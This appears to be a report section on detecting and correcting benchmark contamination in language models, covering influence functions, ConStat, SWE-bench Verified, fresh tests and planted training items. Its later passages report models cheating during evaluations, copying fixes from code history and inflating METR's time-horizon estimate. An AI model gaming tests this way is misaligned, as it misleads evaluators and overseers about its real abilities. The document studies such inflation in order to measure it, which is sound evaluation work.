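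Concentrated influence is also an unreliable sign of memorized answers. A network's correct classifications of hundreds of CIFAR-100 test images each depended on a single training image, but apart from near-duplicates, those test images were new photographs. A language model could similarly learn a rare formula from one web page and apply it correctly to new problems. In the larger model that Ruis and colleagues studied, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions than for factual ones, the opposite of what we would expect if concentration indicated memorization. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but warn that the difference could be noise. For the reasoning question with the most concentrated influence, the most influential document was unrelated to the question.

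### How well the estimates predict retraining

All of this assumes that the influence estimates are accurate. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating *H*⁻¹, fine-tuning that may stop before reaching a minimum, and weight changes that don't necessarily change the model's behavior. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

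Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions can be a poor match for retraining. They say the formula instead approximates what would happen if the weights moved slightly to fit one example better, while a penalty kept both the weights and the model's other outputs near their current values. Because this describes small adjustments to a finished model, it would probably miss a change like grokking.

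*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the methods on a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on invented facts, such as the fixed output of a made-up function. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly which documents contained each one. When each fact appeared in one document, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. When each appeared in 50 differently worded documents, only 45% of EK-FAC's top 50 were correct. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

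One cause is a particular problem for detecting memorization. If a model gives the right token a probability *p*, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − *p*. That factor is 0.5 for a token the model predicts with 50% confidence and 0.01 for one it predicts with 99% confidence, so the formula can detect less of an answer when the model has memorized it well. Yu and colleagues switched to a loss whose gradient lacks this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential tokens. With both changes, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

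They also ran a retraining test on a separate set of facts, removing the documents each method ranked highest. At the largest number of removals, accuracy dropped by 30% with the ordinary version of EK-FAC and by 46% with the improved version. The estimates are therefore informative about the effects of retraining. But the drop was 8% with ordinary TRAK and 40% after the change of loss, so the choice of method and loss can completely change the conclusion.

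Randomness in training adds further error to influence estimates. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) that influence should describe how removing an example changes the distribution of possible outcomes, because the same data can yield different models. Measuring this directly takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes training a small language model 2,550 times to check the effect of removing just 50 examples.

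*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that, with so many methods available, a dishonest user could pick the one that supports a desired claim. A developer under suspicion would have a reason to do so. Committing to one method before seeing any results would remove most of this freedom to choose.

### Access to the training data

Ranking a whole pretraining corpus for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining did, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. Suppose an auditor samples 2.5 billion tokens from a corpus of a trillion, or 0.25%. A leaked item that appears once has a 1 in 400 chance of being in the sample. Even with 100 copies scattered at random, the sample has only a 22% chance of containing at least one. A leaked item can be missing from the ranking simply because nobody scored the documents that contain it.

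Searching the whole corpus for the benchmark first and adding every match to the sample would mostly solve this problem. Sindlinger and colleagues similarly added all the sentences relevant to each fact to their base sample. Influence estimates would then help determine whether a matching text affected the model's answer, which a search can't do.

But the method requires the model's weights and its training data, including the post-training data. Developers of leading models rarely disclose that data, so for most commercial models only the developers could run such an audit.

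## What an evaluator can do about a doubtful score

An evaluator who can't inspect a model's weights or training data can still ask it more questions. If a high score comes from skill, the model should do about as well on other questions that test the same skill. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) turns this check into a statistical test that needs only the model's answers.

### Comparing a score with other tests and other models

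Dekoninck and colleagues call a model contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its result on a similar reference test would predict, whatever the cause. This definition is close to that of inflation given earlier. It also covers a model whose developer never trained on the test items but kept whichever version scored best on them.

Subtracting one score from the other would be misleading if one test is harder, so ConStat corrects for difficulty using a set of other models. It finds where the audited model ranks among them on the reference test, then looks up the benchmark score that has the same rank. If *F* gives the share of these models at or below a score *S*, the estimated inflation is

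$$\delta = S_{\text{bench}} - F_{\text{bench}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{ref}}(S_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

In their illustration, a model scores 72% on the benchmark and 60% on the reference test. Models that score 60% on the reference test typically score only 37% on the benchmark, so the estimate is 35 points (72 minus 37), not the 12-point difference between the model's two scores. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions gives a margin of error.

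The reference test determines what ConStat can detect. Reworded items reveal answers tied to the exact wording, and new questions of the same kind reveal answers tied to particular items. A different benchmark for the same task can reveal gains from practice that are limited to one benchmark, like Olmo 3's gains on MuSR.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. Using new questions, ConStat detected 98.4% of the models. Using reworded questions, it detected 89.1% of those trained on the original wording. The best rival methods reached 70.5% and 84.8%, even though their thresholds had been tuned on items known to be clean. ConStat's estimates closely matched the true gap between the trained and untrained halves of each benchmark (r² = 0.94). However, all 61 models were contaminated, so these detection rates don't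 show how often ConStat would flag a clean one.

ConStat attributed about 8 of Mistral 7B's 39 points on GSM8K to inflation. Comparisons with a different benchmark are harder to interpret. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points higher on GSM8K than its result on another mathematics test predicted. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the tests' formats caused the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and the other test requires an immediate answer.

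ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If a leaked test has raised all their scores by 10 points, a model inflated by the same amount will appear uninflated. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. That's true for a buyer, but someone deciding whether a model can do a dangerous task at all needs the absolute level. A new model that beats every reference model is also a problem, because ConStat then has to extrapolate to predict its score.

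### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

All the leading models were probably contaminated with SWE-bench Verified. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

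The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so they rejected working solutions. If nobody could solve those 82 tasks from the description, a model working only from the descriptions could score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

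A task whose description omits something the hidden tests require can reveal contamination by accident, because a model can hardly pass it without outside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it. It could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark item, but the benchmark isn't meant to measure that knowledge either.

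OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It did not estimate how many points contamination had added. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the top score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew its recommendation.

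The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for another reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied the solution from the project's history of code changes, which they could access during the test. A complexity measure can't detect this copying, because the answer was never in the weights.

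Cheating during a test can matter more than contamination. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, estimated the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours when detected cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. An evaluator should therefore check the records of a test run for cheating before looking for memorized answers.

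### Fresh and private questions

A question written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. LiveCodeBench therefore records the date of each programming problem it collects, and LiveBench draws on recent sources. Evaluators can also keep a test private. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, a process it describes as resource-intensive. For public tests, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique strings that mark a file for exclusion from training. Even a private test is exposed once someone runs it on a closed model, because the questions go to the developer's servers.

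Fresh tests are often small, which makes their scores noisy. Suppose a model gets 80% on a public benchmark of 1,000 questions and 75% on 200 fresh ones. Even if the two sets are equally hard, the margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

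An evaluator can also compare a model's accuracy on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Many researchers have read a drop after the cutoff as a sign of contamination, but *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the drop depends heavily on how the questions are written.

In one study, researchers had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, then tested eight models with different training cutoffs. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after a model's cutoff than on questions from earlier papers. When the researchers instead made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers, accuracy mostly fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points in three models. On a similar set of papers from earlier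 research, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points. LiveCodeBench scores also depended on how the questions were written. Two models scored clearly lower after the cutoff on the original problems, but the drop largely disappeared when a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions.

Zhang and colleagues found a possible explanation using influence functions. They took 40 papers from OLMo 2's training data and ranked 10,000 training documents by their influence on the model's answers to questions based on those papers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the generated ones. Because OLMo 2 had trained on all 40 papers, they warn that the lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination.

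The absence of a drop in accuracy at the cutoff may still be evidence about inflation. If reading a paper in training doesn't help a model answer a hard question about it, the model's score isn't inflated by that exposure. But question difficulty may also change over time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that newer papers may have produced easier questions, which could hide a real drop. An evaluator can partly control for this by giving the same questions to models with different cutoffs and checking whether each model's accuracy falls at its own cutoff.

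### Problems that nobody has solved

If nobody knows the answer to a problem, a model can't have memorized it. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, until Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude could have learned much of the mathematics behind the proof from its training data, but not the proof itself. The proof is also much better evidence of skill than a correct true-or-false answer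 would have been, because anyone could guess that answer.

A result like this is stronger evidence of skill than any score on a public benchmark, but it doesn't show how often the model fails on similar problems. The model also had help. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Unsolved problems can't be reliably ranked by difficulty until someone solves them, and each works as a test only once, because later models can train on the published solution.

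Proofs are also unusual because a computer can check them. Much everyday work depends on judgment, where models are weaker. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator who wants to know how reliable a model is at ordinary work has to give it many ordinary tasks and count the failures.

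### Planting known items to correct a score

The checks so far can cast doubt on a score, but most don't correct it. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers plant some test items in the training data. The developer chooses the items at random, records how many copies of each go in, and keeps others out. After training, the developer can compare the planted and unplanted items to learn how a detector's score relates to the probability that the model has seen an item.

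The correction needs two estimates for each item. One is this probability of exposure, *m*, and the other is the probability *q* that the model would have answered correctly without exposure. Wei and colleagues estimate *q* from how well another language model does on the item. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the item counts as

$$m\,q + (1-m)\,y.$$

A right answer with *m* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.5 therefore counts as 0.6 instead of 1. A simpler version leaves out *q* and gives less weight to items the model has probably seen.

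They tested both versions in simulations with the HUBBLE models, whose uncontaminated counterparts give the true score. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, on sets of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of which were contaminated.

| Contaminated items | No correction | Simple version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
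| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The full version works very well when heavy contamination is random. When the contaminated items are easy, it raises the error from almost zero to 11 points, because the model would have got most of those items right anyway. When they are hard, it removes about half of the error. Real contamination probably isn't random, and an evaluator usually won't know which row of the table applies.

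The simple version needs only about ten planted items, while estimating *q* takes several hundred clean ones. The planted items don't have to come from the benchmark. With Wikipedia passages, the simple version's error on heavily contaminated MMLU questions was 5.5 points, compared with 4.7 when the planted items came from MMLU itself. These figures use a slightly different detector from the table. The experiments covered only exact copies, so they don't show whether the method can correct for semantic duplicates.

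A developer could also use planted items to run the controlled test that per-example complexity scores still lack. The best ordinary detector reached an AUC of only 56% on MMLU items with one copy, which leaves room for improvement. But those items added less than 2 points of error, so detecting them better wouldn't change the score much. A complexity measure would be more valuable if it could detect semantic duplicates, which a developer could test by planting paraphrases.

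### Who can run which test

The table shows what each method requires and who has that access for a closed model, meaning one whose weights the developer keeps private.

| Access needed | Methods | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | ConStat, fresh and private tests, comparisons by date | Anyone who can use the model |
| Token probabilities | Loss, Min-K%, CoDeC, order test | The developer, and outsiders if the developer provides them |
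| Weights | Learning coefficients, per-example complexity scores, weight edits, activation probes | The developer |
| Training data | Overlap search | The developer |
| Weights and training data | Influence functions | The developer |
| Control over training | Planted items | The developer |

Anyone can use the methods in the first three rows on a model with public weights. A few developers, including OLMo's, also publish the training data.

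Evaluators who work with developers get more access than ordinary users, but mostly not the kind that complexity measures need. For its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could query the finished model and a version without safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. The list of what OpenAI provided doesn't include weights or training data. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off, which helps show what a model can do but not whether it memorized the answers.

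Anthropic gave METR a private version of a risk report and extensive other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But in the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

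*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals and training data as highly limited. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) calls for giving outside evaluators a model's activations and permission to fine-tune it. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act already mentions access to activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities), but for a developer's in-house evaluators. Activations would be enough for a probe, while estimating a learning coefficient requires changing the weights many times.

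A developer could run such a test for an outside evaluator, who would choose the method and the items in advance. Wei and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which developers release the items they planted in the training data. An outside evaluator who also had token probabilities could then calibrate a detector without seeing the rest of the data.

### How much a flagged item tells you

If contamination is rare, most of the items that even a fairly good detector flags will be clean. For example, if 5% of a 1,000-item benchmark is contaminated, a detector that catches 80% of contaminated items but also flags 10% of clean ones will flag 40 contaminated items and 95 clean ones.

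| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged items, or about 30%, are contaminated, so an evaluator who deleted every flagged item would also throw out 95 uncontaminated questions.

The evaluator could instead use the number of flags to estimate how much of the benchmark is contaminated. A clean benchmark would produce about 100 flags, and each contaminated item adds 0.7 on average, so 135 flags give an estimate of 50 contaminated items. But this only works if the false-alarm rate is known precisely. If it were 12% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to about 22, and at 13.5% it would be zero.

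A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, both would flag 32 contaminated items and about 10 clean ones, so about 77% of the doubly flagged items would be contaminated. A complexity measure might work as the second detector. Loss tests tend to give false alarms on text that is easy to predict, while per-example complexity scores are high for hard or unusual examples, so their false alarms may fall on different items. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a contaminated benchmark, and it would fail if the complexity score missed leaked items that the model could have solved anyway.

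### The cost of being wrong

An evaluator can do harm by crediting a model with a skill it lacks or by dismissing a real and dangerous capability as memorization. The first mistake can lead people to give the model work it can't do. For example, a company might let it repair important software because it did well on repairs it had already seen. A developer might also use an inflated score to argue that a model is safe, for example on the grounds that it seems good at finding security flaws in code before release.

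The second mistake can be much worse. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity risk in September 2026 and delayed public access. The rating means the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. If OpenAI had dismissed the test results as memorized attacks, it might have released the model without those precautions. Finding a flaw that nobody knew about is good evidence against memorization, for the same reason that proving an unsolved conjecture is.

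A memorized capability can still be harmful. A model that has memorized a working attack can help someone use it against any system that still has the flaw. Showing that the model can't invent new attacks would lower an evaluator's estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

How sure an evaluator needs to be depends on the costs. Suppose unnecessary precautions cost *C*, and releasing a dangerous model without them costs *L*. If *p* is the probability that the capability is real, precautions are worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

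$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If *L* is 20 times *C*, the threshold is about 5%. An evaluator who is 70% sure that a high score on a dangerous task comes from memorization should still take precautions, because the 30% chance that the skill is real is well above the threshold. A buyer who would lose as much from a bad purchase as from missing a good one has a threshold of 50% and should turn the same model down.
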